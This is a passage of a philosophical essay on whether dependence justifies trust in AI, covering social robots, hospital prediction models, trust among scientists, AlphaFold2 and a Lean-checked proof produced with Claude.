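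Coeckelbergh adds the idea of *quasi-trust* for robots that resemble people or animals. Such a robot is not free and cannot make promises, but it can appear to be free and to make them, and people respond to that appearance. *Trusting social robots* (Sweeney, 2022) describes research in which people over 50 lived with a robot that looked like a large rabbit. One participant told the robot that she had little time to talk because her son was coming, and others missed it when the study ended. These responses are better evidence of attachment than of trust, and the participants hardly depended on the robot for anything.

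On Baier's view, dependence gives people an occasion to trust but is not enough to make them do so. She points out that religious believers think they depend on God for everything, yet some of them curse God. Infants depend totally on their parents, yet a few resist them, however uselessly. Most infants do trust their parents, but Baier explains this by arguing that some readiness to trust must be innate, because a newborn that refused food from everybody would die. Infants then keep trusting until somebody destroys their trust.

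Where the causal claim is true, it counts against the justification claim. If people come to trust whatever they depend on, they will trust a bad model as readily as a good one. The nurse's trust would then fail Jacovi and colleagues' test, because it would not fall if the model got worse. Coeckelbergh could answer that this test belongs to the individualist approach, and that all assessment takes place against a background of trust that nobody has assessed. He may be right about the background, but it doesn't follow that any particular model belongs in it. The nurse can examine this model while still taking the lights and the telephone for granted.

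### The appearance of agency

Coeckelbergh holds that "we trust robots if they appear trustworthy", and that creating this appearance supports trust instead of undermining it. Sweeney agrees that the appearance makes trust possible but denies that it makes trust appropriate. She uses a case from the philosopher Jonathan Tallant, in which a girl tricks her five-year-old brother, Wiley, into thinking that his blackboard is communicating with him. Wiley trusts the blackboard and will resent it if it lets him down. Nobody would blame him for trusting it, but his trust is a mistake because it is an ordinary blackboard.

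Sweeney thinks that most people who live with a robot, unlike Wiley, know that it has no inner life and play along, much as they cry over a character in a film. She worries that a robot's friendly behaviour is not evidence of its intentions, because it has none. Among people, friendly behaviour is imperfect but useful evidence of friendly intentions, and if it usually misled us, we could not trust one another at all. Her example is PARO, a robotic baby seal that comforts elderly patients. If its maker secretly fitted it with a device that recorded private conversations for sale to a marketing company, the seal would be as cuddly as before. She concludes that trust in such a robot has to rest on a separate judgment that the product does what its maker advertises and nothing else.

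*Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) argues that people can come to trust robots that lack the properties needed to be trustworthy. It says people should not trust such robots for now, partly because it may be unclear who has to repair the harm if things go wrong.

The hospital's model has no face or voice, so quasi-trust hardly arises. It would arise if the hospital added a bedside assistant that told the patient each evening, "I'll be watching over you tonight." That message would comfort her just as much if the monitor had failed.

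### Whether trust is unavoidable

The claim that trust is unavoidable is common in writing about AI. McKenzie, Janowicz and Kessler (2025), in *Trust in foundation models and GenAI*, say that as users lose the ability to follow a model, "they are forced to replace their lack of knowledge with trust". Better explanations may not remove this need. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, use a mathematical model to argue that explanation can fail even under ideal conditions.

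Truong and colleagues represent what each party knows as a network of concepts, with links between concepts that fit together. To convey a concept the listener lacks, the explainer must find one they both have and lead the listener from it to the new one. Neither can see the other's network, so she has to try her concepts one at a time. To remove the usual obstacles, Truong and colleagues assume that both parties are honest and want the explanation to succeed, that they communicate perfectly, and that the listener accepts any chain of links, however long. Every concept in the explainer's network is also linked to every other, so she never reaches a dead end.

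If the explainer has *N* concepts and shares *K* of them with the listener, then:

expected number of attempts = N / (K + 1)

With 300 concepts of which 29 are shared, she needs 10 attempts on average. If only two are shared, she needs 100. She doesn't know *K*, and each failed attempt suggests it may be smaller than she hoped. Once the expected benefit of another attempt no longer justifies the time it takes, it can be rational for both of them to give up, even though some shared concept would have worked.

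Suppose the developer is trying to explain the hospital's model to the doctor. A successful explanation would save 20 minutes of the doctor's time, and each attempt takes three. If they don't know how much they share and treat every amount of overlap as equally likely, the first attempt has a one-in-two chance of success. If it fails, the second has a one-in-three chance, and after repeated failures attempt *t* has a chance of 1/(t + 1). The sixth attempt therefore has a one-in-seven chance of saving 20 minutes, which is worth slightly less than the three minutes it takes, so they should stop after five failures, even though they estimate that one in seven of the remaining concepts would have worked. If they actually share a tenth of a large network, all five attempts will fail about 59% of the time.

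Truong and colleagues also conclude that people who start out confident that they have a lot in common will rationally persist for longer. They further conclude that, for the same amount of overlap, an explainer who knows more has less reason to begin, because the shared concepts are a smaller fraction of those she might try. So the knowledge that makes an expert or an AI model worth consulting may also make it harder to learn from them.

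The result shows that explanation can fail under good conditions, but not how often it does. The model may be too pessimistic because its explainer searches blindly, whereas a decent teacher begins by asking what the student already knows. But it is too generous in assuming that the explainer has the explanation and only needs to connect it to something familiar, since nobody has an explanation of an essentially opaque system.

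Even if explanation fails, the doctor doesn't have to trust the model. Truong and colleagues describe a choice between rejecting a useful output and accepting it on trust. They also recommend independent verification and a public record of a system's performance in its field, which is how they think people came to trust calculators. But a doctor who relies on that record is doing what a performance-based account recommends. Truong and colleagues also consider trust an inferior substitute for explanation, because someone who accepts a conclusion on trust can't easily adapt it to a new case. They warn that language models are good at producing explanations that sound right, and that people who find these convincing may ask for fewer explanations in the future.

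A weaker version of the unavoidability claim, that everyone must trust somebody about something, is surely true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that without trust people would achieve few of their goals and know very little. But this doesn't make it necessary to trust any particular model, just as needing a loan to buy a house doesn't oblige anyone to use a particular bank. Even if the hospital leaves the patient no choice but to rely on its model, it can't make her trust it.

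### Accepting vulnerability

Baier gives the most promising account of how dependence could be a reason for trust. People need help to create or look after most of what they value, such as their health, their children or their reputation, and anyone close enough to look after something is also close enough to damage it. Baier therefore puts accepted vulnerability at the centre of trust. In her analysis, one person trusts another with something they value and leaves them some discretion over how to care for it. Someone who refused to take this risk would lose the goods that only other people can provide.

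Dependence is a good reason to trust somebody, but not to trust whoever happens to be there. Baier adds that reasonable trust needs good grounds for confidence in the other person's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. The best grounds, she thinks, are that the other person cares about the same thing, as a loving parent cares about a child's health. The patient's need for care explains why she takes a risk in hospital, but it doesn't explain why this particular hospital or model is a good risk.

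Baier also explains that dependence on experts is especially dangerous because people who have discretion can pass off neglect or malice as an honest mistake, keep our trust and go on to do more harm. With the hidden fault, the developer could let each missed patient on the heart medicine pass as one of the 20% it had admitted the model would miss, and no single miss would look suspicious.

The argument fails if the model is the only thing to trust. The model can't bear the patient good or ill will, so she is exposed to it as she would be to a faulty lift. The developer could be the trusted party instead, since Baier counts firms among those people can trust. But then the patient needs reasons to think that the firm cares whether she is well, and her dependence on it doesn't give her any.

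Baier proposes a moral test under which a trust relationship is bad to the extent that either side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance. A husband who counts on his wife's fear of him fails the test, because her fear might turn to resistance if she realised this. A customer who counts on a plumber's professional pride passes, because knowing this usually wouldn't weaken the plumber's pride. A developer could apply the test to itself. Suppose it privately expects the hospital to renew its contract because nobody there has worked out how to leave. The relationship fails the test, because the hospital would probably start looking for a way out if it learned this. Baier makes exceptions, such as the police's reliance on some fear of punishment, and does not claim that hers is the only test.

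### Entitlement without evidence

Another defence of trust holds that people don't need evidence for it, as long as they have no evidence against it. The philosopher Tyler Burge applied this idea to what people tell us. According to his *Acceptance Principle*, a person is entitled to accept an intelligible statement that somebody presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to (as stated in Graham 2018, *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*). If a stranger on a station platform says that the train leaves at nine, you may believe it without first investigating the stranger. Followers of David Hume disagree and say that you need independent grounds for thinking the stranger sincere and competent.

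Burge defended the principle by arguing that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source is, other things being equal, a source of truth. His argument does not rely on how often strangers are right. Its weak point is that liars are rational too, and Graham, who reconstructs the argument, doubts that it succeeds.

Dependence is harder to defend as a reason for trusting chatbots. Until recently, anyone who read a clear and relevant paragraph could assume that a person had understood and meant it. A chatbot can write such a paragraph whether or not the content is true. Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that the strategies people use to judge familiar sources don't carry over easily. A chatbot may well be right more often than the stranger on the platform, but the evidence for that is its track record, and its fluency adds little.

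The hospital's model does not tell anyone anything in this sense, so an account of trust based on entitlement suits it better. In *Trust in Technological Systems*, Nickel (2011) says that to trust a device is to think it worth relying on and to feel entitled to its performance. Someone who presses "save", for example, thinks the computer is *supposed* to save the document. Nickel distinguishes this entitlement from a prediction and from a right enforceable against the manufacturer. His evidence is that people get angry with a car that won't start, but would not be justified in getting angry with a coin that lands tails when they have bet on heads, even though they have something at stake in both cases.

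Nickel concludes that people have a default entitlement to rely on technology unless they have specific reasons for doubt. This entitlement is based on dependence. In a society that runs on technology, nobody could demand a justification for every device and still get through the day, and people can question one device only while relying on many others.

Of the arguments from dependence, this one is the strongest when the trusted thing cannot respond, because it requires only that the thing have a function. But it gives the patient only a default entitlement to trust, which lapses once there are specific reasons for doubt. The poor record of the first Epic sepsis model is a reason to doubt similar models. A purchaser who has read about that record can no longer rely on the default, but a patient who has not perhaps still can, so her entitlement depends partly on how little she knows. Nickel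 accepts that people are better off with a positive justification than with entitlement alone.

The developer can at least partly answer for the device. In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel describes engineers as people who "stand behind" the artefacts that others rely on directly. The doctor's feeling that the alert should have sounded then becomes a complaint that somebody can investigate. But many firms stand behind poor products.

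### Trust that makes people live up to it

The parents who lend their teenager the car trust for a different reason, which is that they hope to make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this *therapeutic trust* and trace the idea to H. J. N. Horsburgh's *The ethics of trust* (1960). In *Trust, hope and empowerment* (2008), Victoria McGeer developed a related view that trust can rest on hope instead of evidence. When we show people that we hope for something from them, we give them a picture of what they could be and a motive to live up to it. Evidence that the trust was well placed may appear only afterwards, and partly because of the trust.

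Some philosophers deny that this is trust in the full sense. Pamela Hieronymi argues that someone who tells a friend a secret, perhaps to strengthen the friendship, while doubting that the friend will keep it does not fully trust the friend. Hardin held that trust is rational only when it responds to evidence of trustworthiness. Even so, the parents may be acting reasonably, whether or not we call it trust, and their reason has nothing to do with the teenager's record.

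The argument fails for the hospital's model because trusting the model has no effect on its scores. A chatbot might answer differently if a user wrote that she was counting on it, but only because the wording of a request affects the output, not because the chatbot had taken on a responsibility.

People at the developer can respond to trust only if they know about it. An engineer who has met the night nurses may well check her work more carefully, but she never learns of the patient's trust. At most, the firm sees it as part of a usage figure, and if usage is rising, the firm may conclude that nothing needs to change. The purchaser, unlike the patient, could tell the developer that the hospital has cut its night-time checks because of the model, and that he expects to hear at once about any fault.

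The purchaser should be careful about going further and trusting the developer in the hope of improving it. The parents mainly risk their own car, although they also put other drivers at some risk. If the purchaser's hope is misplaced, most of the loss will fall on patients who never agreed to the risk.

### Dependence without trust

The main objection to the justification claim is that people depend on things they distrust when they have no choice. A person who hands her wallet to an armed robber relies on him to leave once he has it. Nickel uses this example to show that the idea of willing reliance becomes unclear when there are no good alternatives. He adds that a lack of alternatives to a system does not make it safe.

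Nickel's most telling example is a 2007 paper about electronic voting in the United Arab Emirates. The voters were several thousand citizens appointed by the rulers' courts. The paper treated the lack of recount requests as perhaps the clearest sign that voters trusted the system, and did not discuss what citizens without a vote thought of it. Nickel says that "Do people trust the system?" could mean either "Do they put up with it?" or "If they were free to choose, would they choose it and feel entitled to its good performance?" People can put up with a system they think dangerous, so only their answer to the second question would reveal trust.

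If dependence justified trust, a firm could come to deserve more trust by buying its competitors, and a hospital could do so by abolishing patients' right to refuse its model. Both results are absurd. A defender could reply, more plausibly, that dependence justifies trust only when the stronger party takes care of the weaker. But then the patient's reason for trust is the evidence that the hospital takes care of her, not the fact that she can't leave.

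Trust and reliance also differ when people do have an alternative. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), Pal, Duddu and colleagues interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering topics, one by a person and one by an AI system. Some explanations were deliberately wrong. The students saw the explanations first without labels, then with either correct or swapped labels, and then with the other kind of labelling. They chose the explanation they preferred, rated their confidence and thought aloud.

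The students said they trusted teaching assistants more than AI but turned to AI more often. They were afraid of looking stupid in front of a teaching assistant, or did not want to be a nuisance. One said of AI, "I use it way more than I probably should." Another called it terrible at mathematics but said it was the only help available at two in the morning.

Eight students are too few to show how common this pattern is. Pal and colleagues also learned about reliance mainly from the students' own accounts and did not track how often the students used AI. Still, the study suggests a mechanism in which people judge a source by its competence but choose it for its convenience and privacy. The student who used AI too much also mentioned being able to check its answers in private, so not all of this reliance was foolish.

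*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a much larger survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found a similar gap. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least about 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

That 20% is a minimum, but somebody who uses AI to plan meals may think of medical diagnosis when asked about trust, and can consistently use it for one and distrust it for the other. Many of these people could also presumably stop using AI, so regular use is not the same as dependence. In 17 of the countries, trust had fallen and use had grown since an earlier survey, conducted before the release of ChatGPT. This is some evidence against the causal claim as a general rule, although trust might have fallen further if people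 had not been using AI.

### What dependence requires of others

People's dependence on a model affects what others owe them, although it is not evidence that the model is good. Baier's Tanner Lectures of 1991 discuss principles that the philosopher Thomas Scanlon proposed for anyone who encourages others to rely on them. Such a person must not manipulate people by deliberately raising false expectations, and must take care not to lead them into reasonable but false expectations that would cause them serious loss. If they have raised a false expectation, on purpose or through carelessness, they must take steps to prevent the resulting loss. If they gave a firm assurance, they must do what they said.

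The duty to prevent loss is the most demanding of these, as Baier remarks, and it applies directly to the ward. Suppose the developer carelessly reported that the model catches 80% of patients who deteriorate, and later finds that the true figure is 50%. The hospital has cut its night-time checks because of the old figure, so the developer must tell the hospital quickly and help it protect patients until the checks are back. If nobody had relied on the figure, correcting it in the brochure might have been enough.

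These duties arise because the developer encouraged the hospital to expect something. The patient has never heard of the developer, but her position also creates duties. She can neither inspect the model nor refuse it, so whoever put her in that position has to take the precautions she would otherwise have taken. The harder it is for people to check or avoid a model, the more testing, monitoring and disclosure its developer and operator owe them. Where practical, they also owe an alternative to people who object. A hospital that makes its model compulsory therefore takes on more responsibility than one that lets patients decline it.

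Nickel adds a duty to give people sound evidence of trustworthiness and not win them over with irrelevant or misleading signs. He suggests two kinds of evidence that people can use without understanding statistics. One is that the maker would face an effective penalty if the technology failed. The other is that independent parties who share the user's values have staked their reputations on the technology.

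Nickel argues that even when a technology is good, users benefit from having a reason to believe so. The argument draws on Plato's point that a true belief held without good reason is easily lost. Someone who trusts a social network only because her friends have had no trouble with it may abandon it when one friend blames the site for a leak that was the friend's own mistake. If she also knew that an independent body had checked the site's privacy, she might hesitate to leave. Nickel also thinks that makers owe people this evidence out of respect, because people should be able to make important decisions based on relevant information.

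A strong duty can still go unmet. If the patient knew only that the hospital owed her a good model, she would know what to complain about if it failed, but not whether it worked.

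## Scientists' dependence on models nobody fully understands

Scientists are in a better position than hospital patients because they can often choose their tools, they know how to test them, and colleagues look for their mistakes. But they too depend on much that they cannot check, and for forty years philosophers of science have tried to explain why this is acceptable. They usually argue that scientists have good reason to trust one another, but this explanation doesn't easily fit opaque AI models.

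### Trust inside research teams

The discussion began with Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig argued that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence oneself, as he did in believing that smoking causes lung cancer. If B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons to believe something, B is justified in believing it too, even if B could never follow A's reasons. B's reasons concern A's competence and add no evidence for the belief itself, so a chain of people relying on one another has to end with somebody who has the evidence. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself, because people who insisted on judging everything themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

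Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics experiment to measure how long charm particles last. It took a large team with many specialities, and no member could check the whole result. In *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, Miller and Freiman explain the resulting dilemma: either only the team knows the result, or each member knows it without having all of its justification.

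Critics reply that a team member usually has plenty of indirect evidence, such as a colleague's record and the agreement of other experts. Miller answers with the case of a scientist who hears from two equally reputable colleagues, one with sound evidence and one with defective evidence. The scientist has the same evidence about both colleagues but gains knowledge only from the first. Miller concludes that the colleague must have part of what justifies the scientist's belief.

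Hardwig called this trust "blind", according to *Contextual Trust* (2023), but he also said a scientist has to judge whether a colleague is truthful, competent, careful and aware of the limits of their own knowledge. Training and peer review help keep such judgments sound. Susann Wagenknecht, who observed an interdisciplinary research team, found that its members also questioned each other about their work and noted how well a colleague answered. Miller and Freiman report Hardwig's view that sanctions for scientific fraud are often absent or ineffective, so fear of them cannot be what keeps most scientists honest.

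### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen calls the position that grew out of Hardwig's work the *necessary trust view*, and finds it convincing. Her argument is that it cannot account for much of today's science:

1. When scientists depend on an instrument they do not understand, this is acceptable only if some responsible person understands it, answers for it and can be trusted.
2. No person fully understands an AI model that is essentially opaque, meaning that no human could follow how it works.
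3. Scientists in many fields now depend on such models to justify their claims.

The accepted theory of trust in science therefore does not cover these fields. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of why using the models is acceptable, but she does not conclude that scientists should give them up.

Koskinen argues that someone should understand a scientific instrument even if it works, partly because instruments can have value judgments built into them. Suppose historians use a model to sort two million newspaper articles by whether they portray migrants as a threat. Somebody has to decide how much hostility counts, and whether it is worse to miss a hostile article or to wrongly flag a neutral one. If research assistants did the sorting, a critic could ask them for their criteria and dispute a particular case, but nobody can say exactly what criteria an opaque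 model applied.

Another reason is that opaque models make mistakes that no person would expect. Koskinen describes an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, brightly coloured patch that anyone can print and place in a scene. When the patch was in view, image classifiers labelled the image a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in it. Developers can guard against this fault now that they know of it, but they can't list the ones they haven't discovered.

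Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and a model could count as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. In one version, the scientist must be able to notice when the model goes wrong. A scientist would probably notice if it labelled a seagull as a toaster, but not if it made a subtler error. The philosopher Andy Clark drops this requirement, pointing out that we don't monitor our own memories either. Koskinen replies that science is stricter than everyday life, and that historians don't accept recollections as evidence without question.

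This is a bigger problem for relational accounts than for performance-based ones, which never required anyone to understand the model. On a relational account, a user's trust rests on someone else, who may in turn rely on another person, and Hardwig's chain has to end with a person who has the evidence. If Koskinen is right, the chain for an opaque model ends with developers who cannot explain its output any better than the user can. One would also expect relational accounts to work best in science, since scientists scrutinise each other more closely than most hospitals scrutinise their suppliers.

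Koskinen argues that computational reliabilism, the view that a model's reliability justifies belief in its output, does not solve the problem. She grants that it describes well how scientists use opaque models, but objects that it does not distinguish trust from reliance and has no place for a person who takes responsibility. This objection will persuade only those who already accept that science needs trust, and a reliabilist can reply that the necessary trust view should be rejected instead.

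### Responsibility without full understanding

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, would keep the necessary trust view but loosen it. Peters first narrows the problem by pointing out that many models used in science, such as logistic regressions and decision trees, are not opaque, and that they often predict as well as more complex models on data with clearly meaningful features. The problem remains for images, protein sequences and other data on which opaque models perform better.

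In these cases, Peters distinguishes two meanings of "taking responsibility" for a system. It could require fully understanding how the system works inside, or only being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Koskinen's argument depends on the first meaning, which Peters thinks is too strict. Parents often have no idea why their three-year-old does what he does, but they are still responsible for the damage he causes. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds either, so on the strict meaning nobody, including the scientist, could take responsibility for a scientist's conclusions.

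The example of the child doesn't help much, because being answerable for harm is different from being able to vouch for a claim. Parents may have to pay for a window their child breaks, but nobody would accept a three-year-old's temperature readings just because his parents are liable for him. The comparison with researchers is much stronger, and Koskinen responded to it in 2024.

Koskinen responds, in a passage that Peters (2024) quotes at length in *Living with Uncertainty*, that scientists can make public everything others need to judge a conclusion, whatever mental processes led to it. Researchers who classify data must be able to explain the criteria on request, which they cannot do if they use an opaque model. Peters had also objected that Koskinen's view frees developers of responsibility. She answers that developers may be morally and even legally responsible precisely for building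 tools "for which they are unable to take informed epistemic responsibility".

Peters argues that AI developers can support trust in a model with evidence similar to what human experts offer. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on a brain scan, describe her training and cite her record of accurate diagnoses. Developers can use explanation tools to highlight the part of a scan that most influenced a model, and they can report the model's training and accuracy. They can also test the explanation, for example by masking the highlighted area to see whether the model's performance drops. Some uncertainty will remain, but Peters thinks that trust comes in degrees and that human science never offered certainty either. On this view, scientists can trust developers whose models are accurate, independently validated, designed with scientists and properly monitored,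 and whose explanations are faithful enough for the purpose.

Each seems to be right about some tasks. When the radiologist points to a plaque, her colleagues can look at it and judge for themselves. They can do the same when a tool highlights the plaque, and it hardly matters whether the model actually used it. But this works because people already know how to read brain scans. When a model does something no person can do, a highlighted area gives colleagues little to judge. Peters's reply is therefore most convincing for tasks people can already do, which are the tasks where scientists need the model least.

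Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues partly support Peters in *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries*. Using examples from neuroscience, they argue that AI seems to have displaced people from science only if one looks at a model's outputs and ignores the work people do to design and use it. So there are people to hold responsible, but Koskinen asks whether they know enough.

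### AlphaFold2

AlphaFold2, a model built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape into which a protein's chain of amino acids folds. It works from the sequence of amino acids, a task no person can do, and nobody can say in general terms how it does so. Biologists want to know a protein's shape because it affects what the protein does and which drugs might bind to it, but finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive. By 2020 the main public archive held about 170,000 structures. By 2024 AlphaFold2 had made predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its makers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

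In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. Ortmann argues that scientists are justified in relying on it because researchers have convincingly shown by experiment that it is reliable for particular uses. On this view, scientists must be able to trust that some researchers have tested the model adequately, but they don't need to trust anyone to understand everything it learned in training.

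AlphaFold2 was tested unusually well. Since 1994, biologists have held a contest every two years in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have not yet published, and assessors judge the predictions without knowing which team made them. DeepMind could not have fitted its model to the answers, because they were not public. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold2's predictions were often almost indistinguishable from the experimental results.

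Ortmann's argument succeeds against Koskinen's first premise as she states it, since it shows that someone who has tested a model well can take the place of someone who understands it. This supports performance-based accounts, but relational accounts are still partly right, because few of the biologists who download a structure have assessed the contest, so they trust the people who ran it. Hardwig's chain still ends with someone who has evidence, but the evidence shows how well the model predicts, not how it works.

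The testers also need access to the model, which its owner may refuse. *Scientific slop*, a 2026 article on AI in genomics, reports that DeepMind at first restricted access to AlphaFold 3 and released the code only after pressure from scientists, who worried that they could not reproduce its results. The article adds that AlphaFold had become part of biology's infrastructure before anyone had worked out how to govern it.

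Song (2026) interprets the same example more relationally, arguing that AlphaFold's predictions are reliable because of how they connect to other scientific work and to scientific communities, not merely because they match external objects. This is a plausible description of how biologists came to accept the model, but it seems wrong as an account of what reliability is. A community could build a hundred other projects on a mistaken structure, and a drug designed to fit that structure would still fail to bind.

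### Relying on colleagues without trusting them

Koskinen and Peters agree that science needs trust between scientists, but Machery (2025) denies this in *Science Without Trust*. Machery defines trusting a colleague's report as assuming that the colleague has good reasons for it, and relying on it as assuming only that the colleague is able to have good reasons and is trying to. Baseball managers rely on their best hitters without trusting them to hit the ball, since even the best miss more often than not, and this reliance can be justified. Machery argues that scientists could collaborate on the same basis, provided they chose colleagues by genuine signs of competence and good intentions.

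Machery mentions a senior scientist who discovered that a postdoctoral researcher in her group had fabricated his exciting data. She had stopped reviewing the original data because she wanted to believe the results. If research required trust, she would have to either give up research or keep trusting people when she no longer thought it justified. Machery answers that she can keep relying on people while looking for better evidence about them.

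If Machery is right, the necessary trust view loses its main support and Koskinen's problem becomes less serious. But it doesn't follow that scientists may rely on AI models in the same way, because the kind of reliance Machery describes assumes that the other party is trying to get things right. A model may have no intentions, in which case scientists can assess only its competence, and the evidence for that is its performance.

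Machery's distinction seems to describe how many biologists treat AlphaFold. *Starting at Go*, a 2023 article, reports that every laboratory its author knows uses it, often speculatively. Yet in a survey by Hill and Stein, only 6% of structural biologists said they "usually or always trust the results", according to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog sceptical of the grander claims for AlphaFold. The blog adds that researchers are now publishing more experimental structures. These specialists apparently use a prediction as a good first guess and check it when it matters.

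### Knowledge that no person has

Zakharova (2025), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, reports that most scientists who use AlphaFold accept its predicted protein structures without checking them. In drug discovery, for example, researchers feed a predicted structure into software that proposes molecules to fit it. They later test the molecules in the laboratory but not the structure, since checking every structure would defeat the purpose of predicting it.

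Zakharova asks whether such a prediction is scientific knowledge, and presents three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Nothing can be scientific knowledge if no human has any way of knowing it.

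The second claim explains why astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061, while a guru with an excellent record of predicting discoveries would not know about them just because of that record. AlphaFold resembles the guru in that nobody has a general theory of protein folding from which its predictions follow. Zakharova nevertheless keeps the first two claims and gives up the third. On this view, AlphaFold has implicitly grasped a principle of protein folding, and science as a whole knows that principle although no scientist does.

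This claim rests on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise. For Bird, something counts as knowledge if it takes the form of claims, there are mechanisms to filter out false ones, and other parts of science can use it. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's output meets all three conditions.

This resembles one side of Hardwig's dilemma, on which only the team knows the result. In the charm experiment, though, somebody on the team understood each part of the work, even if nobody understood all of it. If AlphaFold contains a principle of folding, nobody knows that part. It also may not contain one. *Starting at Go* compares AlphaFold to Kepler, whose laws predicted the orbits of the planets long before Newton found the principles behind them. The model might rely on shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold in nature,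 a possibility that Zakharova mentions but sets aside.

A more modest solution would weaken the second claim, so that a prediction can also count as knowledge if a well-tested method produced it. Zakharova objects that this shows only that the predictions are reliable, which we already knew. But someone choosing a structure for drug research may not need to know more than that.

### Neither instrument nor expert

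Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep-learning models, the large neural networks behind most opaque AI, but doubts that a good record is enough. The overall record of deep learning is weak evidence about any one model, partly because nobody counts the failed attempts. A particular model's test results are better evidence, but models with equally good results can behave very differently once scientists use them. For example, two models might each classify 98% of test galaxies correctly, but on images from a new telescope one might get 97% right and the other 80%. Scientists could not have told which model to choose from the test scores, or by inspecting the models, because both are opaque.

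Scientists rely on a mercury thermometer because it exploits a physical regularity, on a simulation because it carries out a procedure based on theory, and on a human expert because they can presume that the expert reasons by accepted standards. Duede argues that none of these reasons applies to the inner workings of a deep-learning model, so the model's reliability must be justified in a way that philosophers have not yet described.

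Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, puts more weight on demonstrated performance, arguing that some AI systems are epistemic authorities because they are demonstrably reliable and epistemically superior to their users. Their outputs should then replace a user's own reasons instead of being added to them. Hardwig recommended a similar attitude towards human experts, but he could assume that the expert had conducted an inquiry and had the evidence. Duede and Koskinen think this assumption fails for opaque models.

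Duede's objection counts against relying on test scores alone, and performance-based accounts can address part of it by requiring tests under the conditions of use. It doesn't show that a new kind of justification is needed. As in London's lithium example, evidence of results can be enough. The second telescope is a reason to test the galaxy models again.

### A proof that a computer can check

In November 2026 mathematicians accepted a result from an opaque model without having to trust the model. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, 2026). He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the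 finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step of a mathematical argument follows from the ones before. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who does not work for Anthropic, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that separate computer checks confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

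Koskinen's worry does not arise here. In her view, a scientific justification must be public and independent of the thinking that produced it. She accepts, following a later paper by Duede, that opaque models are harmless as a source of ideas if the ideas are justified separately. Claude also helped write the justification, but every line of it is open to inspection. The justification therefore does not depend on how Claude reached the proof or how much Anthropic wanted it to be right.

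Mathematicians still had to trust the checking program, which could have a fault that lets a false step through. But the part of Lean that does the checking is small, and other programmers have written separate programs that repeat its work, so a false proof would have to pass all of them.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that the zeta function is zero only at some well-understood points and at points on one particular line. If somebody had defined the function wrongly, the proof could be valid but prove a different statement. An author could also slip in an extra assumption. People have to check for both problems, but they need to read only the statement, the definitions behind it and the list of assumptions, which are a tiny part of the 17 million lines.

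Most people, including most mathematicians, did not check any of this themselves. They trust Rubinstein and the Lean community, much as Hardwig trusted physicists. But anyone with the skill and a suitable computer can repeat the check, so a careless or dishonest report would soon be exposed.

Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) draws on comments by the mathematician Terence Tao to argue that an answer is fragile if nobody can survey the steps that led to it. Somebody very skilled has to check it, so justification has a social side even in mathematics. With the proof checker Lean, nobody needs to read the proof to know that the hypothesis is true, but somebody skilled will still have to study it to learn why. At ten seconds a line, reading the original proof would take almost 24 years of full-time work, while the short version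 would take a little over five weeks.

### How many sciences have a proof checker

Lean's check covers every step, costs far less than finding the proof, and doesn't depend on the model that wrote it. Few sciences have a check with all these advantages. Engineers can prove in a similar way that a piece of software meets its specification, although the specification may be wrong, just as a formal statement may be. Elsewhere the available checks are weaker:

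| Output of a model | How people can check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | A program checks every step | Whether the formal statement says what people think it says |
| A forecast of tomorrow's rain | Wait a day | Whether to act on it today |
| The structure of one protein | An experiment on that protein | The millions of structures that nobody tests |
| A sorting of two million newspaper articles | People reread a sample | Which unread articles are wrong, and where the category should end |
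| A projection of the climate in 2100 | Comparison with past climate | Whether the model holds under new conditions |

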